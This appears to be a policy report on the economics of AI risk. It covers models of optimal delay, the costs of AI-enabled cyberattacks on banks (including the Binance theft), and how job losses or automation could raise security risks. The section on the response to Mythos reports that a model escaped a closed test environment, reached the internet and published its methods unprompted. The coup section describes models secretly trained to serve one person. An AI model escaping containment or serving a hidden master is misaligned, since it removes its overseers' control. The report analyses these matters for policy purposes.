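If risk aversion, γ, is 1 or lower, people don't shift towards safety fast enough, so catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and faster growth can bring it closer. Avoiding catastrophe also requires safety measures effective enough that a society could reduce the annual risk by holding its consumption steady and spending all its additional output on safety. Most estimates of γ are above 1, but nobody knows whether safety spending on AI is that effective.

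A more serious problem for AI is that protective technology has to speed up along with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else can reduce the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero. An AI company would come close to this case if it used better models to speed up its capabilities research while its safety research continued at the old pace.

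The result also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping before the most dangerous ones lowers it. If rushing makes experiments much riskier, acceleration can raise the total. Better safety policy may offset this, because some measures cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at every laboratory in a city, though each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

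Finally, the extra wealth makes people safer only if someone spends it on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the early research, one participant objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Growth would also fail to make people safer if AI took control before they became rich enough to pay for more safety.

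Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, the safest rate may be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. 2PM takes this as a general argument against slowing down, which is broader than the economists' own conclusion. In the 2024 version of their paper, they say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also think that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of all research. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence against halting technology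 in general than against delaying the most advanced AI models.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Gan examines a delay of that narrower kind. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of people losing control of AI will never exceed a ceiling, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, because a rival might take the lead during a longer delay. Whether the regulator can keep both depends on how well safety research protects against this loss of control, which nobody has measured.

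The numerical scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. The ceiling on danger is about 5% a month for three leading companies combined. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times over that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the companies devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months, within the 30-month deadline. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

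Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The companies spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the original pace requires only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan, mentioned earlier, leaves an 8% risk, and customers would receive no service until month 30. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the assumed level, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years instead of 13%.

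The ceiling alone guarantees little, because a risk of about 5% a month compounds to 77% over 30 months. The plan's total risk is much lower only because its monthly risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Delay can also increase the risk. One proposal would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and would lengthen development by a year. If the safety research achieved nothing, the proposal would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about lingering at a dangerous level applies within AI development too, unless people use the extra time productively.

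The best time to pause depends on how safety research develops. In Gan's main case, an early pause is best because knowledge gained at the start protects every later model. If, as models improve, safety research triples in productivity and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves to the tenth month.

### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay, depending on whose lives he counts. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. By his figures, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay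 of more than ten million years. His maxipok rule rests on the same reasoning.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 paper, counts only people already alive, who on the figures given earlier have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 with superintelligence. If the chance of dying is the same every year, one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting and loses the chance of a much longer life. Let *p* be the current risk that superintelligence kills everyone. Counting only years of life, these assumptions imply that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers *p* by more than

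(1 − *p*)/40 − 1/1,400

The first term is the loss from people dying before the launch, and the second accounts for the year everyone else lives in the meantime. When *p* is 20%, the risk has to fall by at least 1.9 percentage points a year. One percentage point of risk is therefore worth about six months of delay, compared with ten million years in the 2003 paper. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the same percentage point would be worth three years.

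The interests of older and younger people also conflict, which the average doesn't show. With *p* at 20%, someone who expects to live another eight years should want the launch to proceed unless a year's delay would cut the risk by almost ten percentage points. For someone with 60 years left, a cut of 1.3 points is enough to justify waiting. Both figures assume everybody would receive the life-extending treatments. People who don't expect to be able to afford them have much less reason to hurry.

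Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. During the pause, safety researchers could study the system that people intend to use. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If companies kept adding computing power during the pause, for example, progress might be dangerously fast afterward.

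### What would favour waiting

| Model | What people learn | What they can't undo | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming, as time passes | Adoption in some sectors | A planner, compared with private companies | Adopt gradually, with the least harmful sectors first |
| Gans | How harmful AI is, from real use | Adoption, in some cases | Regulators | Adopt sooner, especially if people can reverse it |
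| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Nothing, since the risks are known | Existential catastrophe | A planner who weighs consumption against safety | Faster general progress usually lowers total risk |
| Gan | How to make models safer | Loss of human control | A regulator who sets rules in advance | Delay helps if safety research is productive enough |
| Bostrom's 2026 paper | How to make superintelligence safer | Extinction, and deaths during the delay | Somebody acting for people alive now | Wait only while the risk is falling fast |

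These conclusions apply to different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A government could encourage offices to use existing AI, speed up vaccine research and still delay the next, more dangerous model. The case for waiting is strongest for that model, because a mistake with it might be impossible to correct.

The strength of the case for waiting depends partly on facts that governments can check. They could record how many serious harms companies find in tests and how many are discovered only after release. If tests find most of them, waiting for test results is worthwhile. Governments could also measure whether dangerous behaviour becomes rarer as safety research continues, though a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. A delay is hard to justify if the measured danger hardly falls in that time.

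It also matters whether users can return to working without AI. A hospital that keeps its trained staff and regularly practises working without AI can safely adopt it earlier than one that has dismissed them. Between countries, the size of the lead matters most. Gan uses an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the lead were only a few weeks, a pause by the leader alone would allow little time for safety research.

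Governments can also track whether safer, specialised systems are already lowering death rates, since people alive today would then lose less by waiting.

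## What do security failures and security measures do to the economy?

A growth forecast that ignores security leaves out two kinds of economic loss. Attacks and accidents destroy output or scare people away from ordinary business. The measures that prevent them use money and staff, and keep useful technology from people who would have used it well. In the earlier test for separate analysis, both losses lower *G*, the value of the economy without a catastrophe, so they matter even to someone who thinks a catastrophe will never happen.

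### How an attack spreads through the financial system

Finance offers the best evidence because central banks and regulators studied attacks on banks closely during 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI threatens finance mainly by making familiar attacks faster and more numerous, and much less by creating new kinds of attack.

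Banks run on the same operating systems, cloud services and free software libraries, so a hacker who finds a flaw in one of these can use it against many banks. Human hackers have to work through their targets one at a time, and a warning from the first victim may reach the others before they are attacked. AI agents could try the flaw on hundreds of banks in one night. Even a bank with excellent defences stops working if its cloud provider does. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank pointed to recent outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason not to rely on a single supplier.

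The damage reaches the rest of the economy through payments. A shop that can't take cards can't pay its wholesaler, which then can't pay its drivers. Suppose an attack halts payments for five working days in a country that produces $12 billion of output a day. If a fifth of all activity stops, and companies later make up half of the lost output, the country loses $6 billion, or 0.2% of a year's output.

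Lost confidence in banks could cost much more. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a sound bank fails if enough customers want their money at once. After an attack on one small bank, customers of similar banks can't tell whether theirs is next, so the safest choice for each is to withdraw. The surviving banks then lend less, and companies that were never attacked can't borrow. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, described such runs in a set of scenarios. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026), the scenarios range from a gradual loss of trust in smaller banks to coordinated attacks on payment systems, with false rumours making matters worse.

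Security repairs can themselves cause damage. Somebody who finds a flaw usually gives the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before telling the public, but the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* explains that advanced models can turn a flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, where experts needed days or weeks. If many serious flaws are found at once, a bank has to choose between leaving some of them open and installing repairs that it hasn't properly tested, which can do serious harm. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest US companies directly lost $5.4 billion.

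### The response to Mythos

Regulators became much more worried after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the model in the British hacking exercise, and withheld it from the public. Adrian and colleagues report that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos scored 84% on a test of attacking the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model. During a safety test, it also escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and published details of its methods without being told to.

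The model's ability to hack came with general improvements in programming and reasoning; Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. Those improvements also make a model valuable to ordinary businesses, so it is hard to get the economic gains from better programming without the security risk.

In June the ESRB raised its rating of cyber risk to the financial system from "elevated" to "severe" (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). In July the European Central Bank (ECB) gave eurozone banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. The ECB also postponed a separate survey of the banks' computer systems to free up staff, so older threats received less attention.

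The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators across countries. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in an August letter that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system (FSB, 2026). The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (2026) interprets the letter as ranking such attacks above every other danger. That may be too strong, because in its press release the FSB calls cyber risk "the most immediate concern" in a passage about advanced AI, and it also warns of a disorderly fall in markets.

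By November the Bank of England was planning to include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how banks cope with disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) also reports that 88% of the financial firms that answered a survey expected AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. That figure doesn't measure how much the impact would cost.

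Most of this concern is based on what models can do in tests. There is less evidence about real attacks, and some of it comes from companies that sell protection. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that intruders now need 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they enter to others on the network. The ECB's researchers used a European database of attacks, but EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) notes that some of the recorded increase may be due to the database's broader inclusion criteria since 2023. As of early December 2026, no AI-enabled attack has caused a banking crisis.

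### The Binance theft

The largest loss so far in which AI played some part is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The previous record for a cryptocurrency theft was $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes months of preparation for a theft from Binance. In June an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September they lured another employee into a fake job interview and had him download an infected "assignment". On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the devices of two more engineers. One of these devices had permission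 to install software on the company's systems, and nine days later the attackers used it to reach the service that approves withdrawals. The thieves moved 233 million units of one currency, XRP, in four minutes, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*.

People immediately disagreed about how much AI had to do with the theft. The day after it happened, security specialists in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, quotes the Cornell economist Eswar Prasad as saying that AI was "undoubtedly turbocharging" hackers in general. The analytics firm Chainalysis inferred from thousands of rapid transactions that the thieves had automated their money laundering, though an ordinary program can do that without AI.

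Binance's report on 3 November changed the argument by showing that the AI tool used in the hack was Binance's own. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers this the only new element. In his view, the fake recruiter, the infected files and the overly broad permissions required no language model. According to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao told an interviewer that AI was making hacking easier and that every bank was at risk. Zhao is still a Binance shareholder, and the breach looks less like Binance's fault if the whole industry faces the same problem.

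Segal has the better case on the published facts. The theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers cleverer, but better evidence that a company that gives an AI tool wide access to its systems also gives that access to anyone who takes control of the tool. Such losses come from adopting AI, so they should rise as more companies adopt it, unless companies also become more careful.

The damage from the theft didn't spread in the way regulators fear. Binance absorbed the loss, had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 31 October, and soon reported more money coming in each hour than going out. Bitcoin fell about 6% from its high for the week, though other news may have contributed. Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. A smaller company might have failed, and its customers might have lost their savings.

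Most of a theft is a transfer, because the thieves have what the victim lost, so it would also be wrong to subtract $6.3 billion from the world's output. The economy as a whole loses the work spent on investigation and repair, the business that stopped in the meantime, and the cost of extra protection. How the thieves use the money may matter more than any of these losses, particularly when they work for a hostile state.

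### The cost of a pandemic

An engineered virus, or one that escaped from a laboratory, could do far more economic damage than a theft. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion of this, and deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health made up the rest. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, but a virus with the same effects would cost about as much wherever it came from.

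The $7.6 trillion figure is probably too high, because the estimate dates from October 2020, before there were vaccines, and US output recovered faster than forecasters then expected. The figure covers a decade, which is partly why it is so much larger than the loss of nearly 4% of GDP in the earlier comparison between Covid-19 and spending on AI safety.

Pandemics happened long before AI, so only the added risk counts as a cost of AI. If AI raised the yearly chance of another $16 trillion pandemic by one percentage point, the average cost to the United States would be $160 billion a year, although in most years the cost would be zero.

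### Who pays for protection

Restricting access to a model is the simplest protection, but it disadvantages those left out. Anthropic offered Mythos by invitation to a small group of US technology, security, finance and software companies, according to Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026). The programme, Project Glasswing, gave them time to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Eurozone banks were still outside it in July. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted institutions outside the United States to have access so that the restriction wouldn't distort competition, according to Realtid's *ECB och IMF varnar*.

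The excluded banks can't use the best tool to find flaws in their own programs, which is a security problem as well as a commercial one. The ESRB warns that the weakest institution may affect the stability of the whole system. Adrian and colleagues worry most about poorer countries, which use the same software as rich ones but have fewer people to repair it.

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to prepare before other models match it. ECB researchers found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler hacking tests within four months of its announcement, while only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests. A few months is enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used programs, but probably not to modernise a bank's old computer systems. Nobody seems to have estimated what the excluded companies lost in that time, or how much Anthropic lost in sales.

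The cost of export controls on chips is somewhat easier to see, at least for the companies that sell them. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that US companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls lost about $130 billion in market value altogether. The study covers a longer period and more than AI chips, and a fall in share prices reflects the profits that investors expect to lose over many years.

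A seller's loss can be larger than its country's loss. When factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, a manufacturer can sell to an American data centre the chips it would have sold to a Chinese one. Nvidia's write-off was so large because it had already ordered or made chips that few other customers wanted. The controls also harm Chinese AI companies and their users by making computing slower or more expensive. American accounts don't include this harm, which the controls' designers see as the purpose of the policy.

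Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Suppose that leaving out texts about cyberattacks cut a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The model would keep most of its ability to attack, but its failure rate would double, from 10% to 20%, for a security tester using it to find flaws in a client's network.

Removing the material would then noticeably hinder honest testers for a modest gain in safety, and that gain could be temporary. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a motivated group could train it on the missing material. A hacking test also wouldn't show whether the removal had made the model worse at ordinary programming, and that loss would matter far more to the economy.

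Banks' own defences are probably the largest expense, and they burden small banks most. The most effective measures divide a network into sealed sections, so that an intruder who enters one can't reach the others. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) describes such controls as often costly and complex. Part of the cost is the same for banks of any size. A system that costs €5 million a year takes 0.05% of the income of a bank that earns €10 billion, but 5% for one that earns €100 million. Some small banks may have to merge or give up services, which would leave customers with less choice and the financial system with fewer, larger targets.

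### What remains after the damage

Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the costs of security failures and security measures could decide which countries and companies gain the most from AI, as well as reducing the gains. The pentathlon consists of five contests between nations: to build the most advanced AI, to use it throughout the economy, to supply it to the rest of the world, to apply it in their armed forces, and to avoid a race that ends in disaster. Jackson thinks that finishing the first contest, which much of the debate about AI policy treats as a sprint, only starts a marathon in which the benefits of AI build up year by year while accidents, misuse and disruption reduce them.

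He expects such incidents to be normal. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complicated systems with closely connected parts, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that already fit this description. The value of AI is then its benefits minus the damage, and a strategy should aim to maximize this net value instead of the gross benefit.

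Jackson sets out four scenarios in which the benefits are large but the damage ranges from small to far greater than the benefits. In the two middle scenarios, benefits and damage are nearly equal, and he shows that a country which gets advanced AI later can overtake the winner if its losses are only 5% lower.

In an invented example, AI brings each of two countries a benefit of 100 a year. The winner suffers damage of 95 a year, so it keeps 5. The runner-up starts three years later and suffers damage of 90.25 a year, so it keeps 9.75, and its total gain catches up with the winner's about six years after the winner started. If the winner's damage is 103 instead, the winner loses 3 a year while the runner-up gains about 2.

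If the damage is only 20, however, the winner keeps 80 a year and the runner-up 81, so catching up takes 243 years. Jackson's result depends on damage that nearly cancels the benefits. He says that resilience matters less in the more favourable scenarios, and he considers the most favourable one the likely best case because incidents so far have been modest. The scenarios are illustrations and are not based on measured losses. The comparison also does not deduct the cost of resilience, which could use up an advantage of 5%.

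His definition of damage is also broader than this report's definition of security risks, because it includes unrest over lost jobs, which begins with the peaceful use of AI. His argument still weakens the assumption that spending on security comes at the expense of growth. For example, a bank that can restore its systems in an hour may be willing to use AI for payments, while a more fragile competitor has to wait.

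### How far out a growth forecast could be

A forecast that omits these losses is probably too high, but the error in the growth rate is easy to exaggerate. If attacks and accidents take the same share of output every year, the forecast gets the level of output wrong and the growth rate right. The growth rate is wrong only if the share changes. When losses rise from a share *a* of output to a share *b* over *T* years, leaving them out overstates annual growth by roughly

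(*b* − *a*)/*T*

Leaving security losses out of a growth forecast matters much more for people who expect AI to have modest effects than for those who expect explosive growth. Suppose losses rise from nothing to 5% of output over ten years. A forecast of 10% annual growth that ignored them should have been about 9.4%, which is still extraordinarily fast. A forecast of 2% should have been about 1.5%, a quarter lower.

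A rise to 5% would require far more damage than anybody has recorded. The Binance theft came to less than 0.01% of world output, even if the whole sum counts as a loss, and a hundred such thefts a year would come to about 0.5%. If AI raised world output by 5%, or around $6 trillion, cancelling that gain, as happens in Jackson's middle scenarios, would take nearly a thousand such thefts a year. Those scenarios are therefore unlikely to result from frequent medium-sized crimes, but they could result from pandemics, long failures of payment systems or banking crises.

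Such events are rare, and an economist who forecasts the most likely path for the economy can reasonably leave out a disaster with a 1% chance of happening this year. But a finance minister who uses that forecast to plan spending over 20 years needs to account for the disaster, because a 1% chance each year amounts to an 18% chance of it happening at least once in that time.

Some forecasts may instead be too pessimistic. Forecasts that extend past trends already include losses from ordinary crime and accidents, so they omit only the increase in those losses. AI also helps defenders find flaws and stop fraud, and losses could eventually fall below today's. The ESRB expects these benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years, with higher risk in the meantime. On that view, forecasts for the late 2020s are more likely to be too optimistic than forecasts for the 2030s.

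GDP is an incomplete measure of the losses from security failures. It doesn't subtract stolen money or deaths, and it rises when a government hires more people to defend its networks. A GDP forecast could be accurate even in a year when hackers emptied thousands of savings accounts and much of the new spending only repaired the damage.

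## Can economic disruption become a security risk?

Security failures damage the economy, and economic change can make security failures more likely. Studying the economy separately from security therefore works only when the policies being compared leave the chance of catastrophe, *p*, unchanged. If unemployment or a lopsided boom raises *p*, employment policy also affects security.

Economic disruption could become a security risk in five main ways. Governments might stop needing their citizens. People who lose their work might turn to violence. Automated armies and offices might let a few people seize power. Uneven growth might set countries against each other. Finally, AI companies might become too important for governments to restrain. Each of these requires several steps, so it can't be more probable than its least probable step.

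### Governments that no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their societies without an attack by any human or machine. They point out that citizens influence a government explicitly, through actions such as voting, and implicitly, because it needs them to pay taxes, run the economy and staff the army and police. That need limits how badly it can treat them. They think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

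AI could remove this influence gradually. It would first take over most work, so tax revenue would come from AI companies' profits instead of wages. The government would then lose little if its citizens stopped working or cooperating, so it would have less reason to listen to them. It would also have fewer human officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders. Eventually citizens would lose rights and services and be unable to win them back.

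Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from workers' wages and spending. A month-long general strike costs it about $6.7 billion, so granting a demand that costs $3 billion is cheaper. If AI companies come to pay $90 billion of the total and workers only $10 billion, the same strike costs about $0.8 billion, and the government saves money by refusing.

This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to faster competitors, and a country that does the same falls behind its rivals. Expectations speed up the change, because students won't train for work they think AI will soon do, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

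Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on benefits or investments but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. They argue that a permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe, in which case the peaceful use of AI could create an existential risk by itself.

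### What oil states show

The closest existing comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they collect payments for a resource and rely less on taxing their citizens. Some neglect schools and hospitals, which is part of what economists call the resource curse. The "intelligence curse" is the similar danger that governments and companies will stop investing in people once their income comes from AI. It could be worse than the resource curse, since oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells.

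However, oil states differ greatly. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, both kept the same autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate was still above 100. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

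*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) misses this variety. It wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the countries where oil income has left most citizens in abject poverty. Oman still gives some support to the fear about AI, because the threat of revolt made its rulers generous, and AI surveillance and automated police could remove that threat.

Norway is the best counterexample. It has saved its oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But when Norway found oil, it had already been a stable democracy for more than 60 years and had an honest and capable civil service. In a 2019 study of the political effects of oil discoveries, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic afterwards, but those already fairly democratic did not.

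The weakest step in the chain is therefore the claim that a government that doesn't need its citizens' work will stop answering to their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of AI agents, raises the same objection, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a very large income they did not earn. It doesn't show that they could keep it if nobody needed them, because Norway still raises most of its revenue outside the oil industry and staffs its army, courts and tax offices with Norwegians.

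In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account is too smooth because it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back before AI has taken over very much. He argues that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

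Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, and that a country that holds back will fall behind others. Resistance might fail for these reasons, but it could still occur. Jedlička's objection is therefore a reason to think a quiet loss of control is less likely and open conflict more likely.

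### Lost work and unrest

Conflict over lost jobs could become a security risk in several steps. People lose their jobs to AI and can't find comparable work, and some of them join riots or extremist movements. Then either a small group uses AI to attack people, or a frightened government uses it to suppress dissent. The disorder involves misuse of AI only if this last step happens.

A well-known historical case is the "Captain Swing" riots in England, named after a mythical leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. There were about 3,000 riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832, according to a policy brief by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, quoted in Conversable Economist (2019). Farm labourers burned down farmhouses and drove out the officials who administered poor relief, but above all they smashed threshing machines, which had taken over an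 important part of their paid work.

Simply comparing parishes with and without the machines could mislead. For example, farmers might have avoided buying machines where labourers were already rebellious, which would hide the machines' effect. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, therefore compared parishes by how much heavy soil they had, which predicted where farmers would adopt the machines but did not result from local politics. This separates the effect of the machines from the effect of existing anger, as long as heavy soil didn't cause unrest in some other way. On this evidence, the machines were an important cause of the riots.

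There was less rioting where labourers could find other jobs, and the machines caused more of it where enclosure, the fencing-off of common land, had already made workers poor. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that somebody will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry.

For predictions about AI, the most important factor is whether displaced workers can find other jobs. UBS Center's *Rage against the machines*, a summary for policymakers, mentions that computers took over routine tasks from telephone operators and secretaries. Those workers did not destroy the machines, probably in part because other offices were hiring. If AI took over several kinds of office work at once, as Amodei fears, displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move to.

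Government budget cuts can add to the anger. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and Anarchy*, compared budget cuts with unrest across Europe from 1919 to 2008 and found that countries became less stable after cuts. Spending cuts had a strong effect on protests, while tax increases had only a small one. Recessions cause both budget cuts and anger, so they repeated the test with budget figures adjusted for the state of the economy, and with cuts that governments had chosen to make, and still found the link. A government that loses income tax revenue to automation would therefore risk more unrest by cutting services than by taxing others.

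They found the link only in democracies. This may be because people in a dictatorship are afraid to protest, in which case having few protests is a poor measure of how content people are. AI surveillance could suppress protest in the same way in a country that used to be free.

Evidence about extremism is less clear. *Climate of Hate*, a study of far-right voting and hate crime in Germany, reviews earlier research on unemployment. One early study found that unemployed Germans in 1932 tended to vote for extreme parties, both Nazi and Communist. Later work linked unemployment to Nazi success in the 1932 and 1933 elections, but not in 1930. More recent studies find that far-right parties do better where unemployment is high. These findings are correlations, and they concern voting rather than violence.

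The last step, from anger to AI-assisted attacks or repression, is the weakest. Historical studies count riots, protests and votes, which involve thousands of people. An AI-assisted attack might need only a few, so the average mood of the unemployed matters less than the behaviour of very unusual individuals. If five million people lost their jobs and one in a million of them wanted to commit mass murder, there would be five such people. Studies of riots can't show whether losing a job makes someone want to do that.

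### What the labour market shows so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for early signs of job losses in payroll records from the American company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same group of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

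Young workers have fared worse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and there is no comparable gap among older workers.

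Fortune (2026) lists other explanations from critics. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed remote work or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and allow for remote work. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the study, gives reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

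Results from other countries are mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. According to a November 2026 Head Topics report, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI hardly affects.

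Governments still need their citizens' work about as much as they did in 2022, so the first mechanism has hardly begun. The second could start with young people who can't find a first job. A shortage of openings is less visible than a mass dismissal, and the people affected are spread out rather than concentrated in one village or factory. That may make organised protest less likely, but it could also keep governments from noticing the problem until it is large.

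### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The lawmakers met anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited this to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

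The chain that leads to an AI-enabled coup begins when governments and companies replace soldiers, police and officials with AI, mostly to save money or keep up with rivals. A small group gains control of these systems and gives orders that people would have refused but automated forces might follow. The group then takes power or refuses to give it up.

The group could gain control in several ways. A head of government could openly have military systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. An engineer or executive at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve her, and the model might still serve her after the company sold it to the army. Or a few people could keep a far more capable model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than their opponents.

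Automating a government office can also weaken this protection, even if the only aim is to cut costs. Suppose a president illegally orders the tax authority to open his opponents' files, which requires the help of 20 officials. If each official independently has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that all 20 comply and stay silent is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If automation reduces the staff needed to two technicians, that chance rises to 81%.

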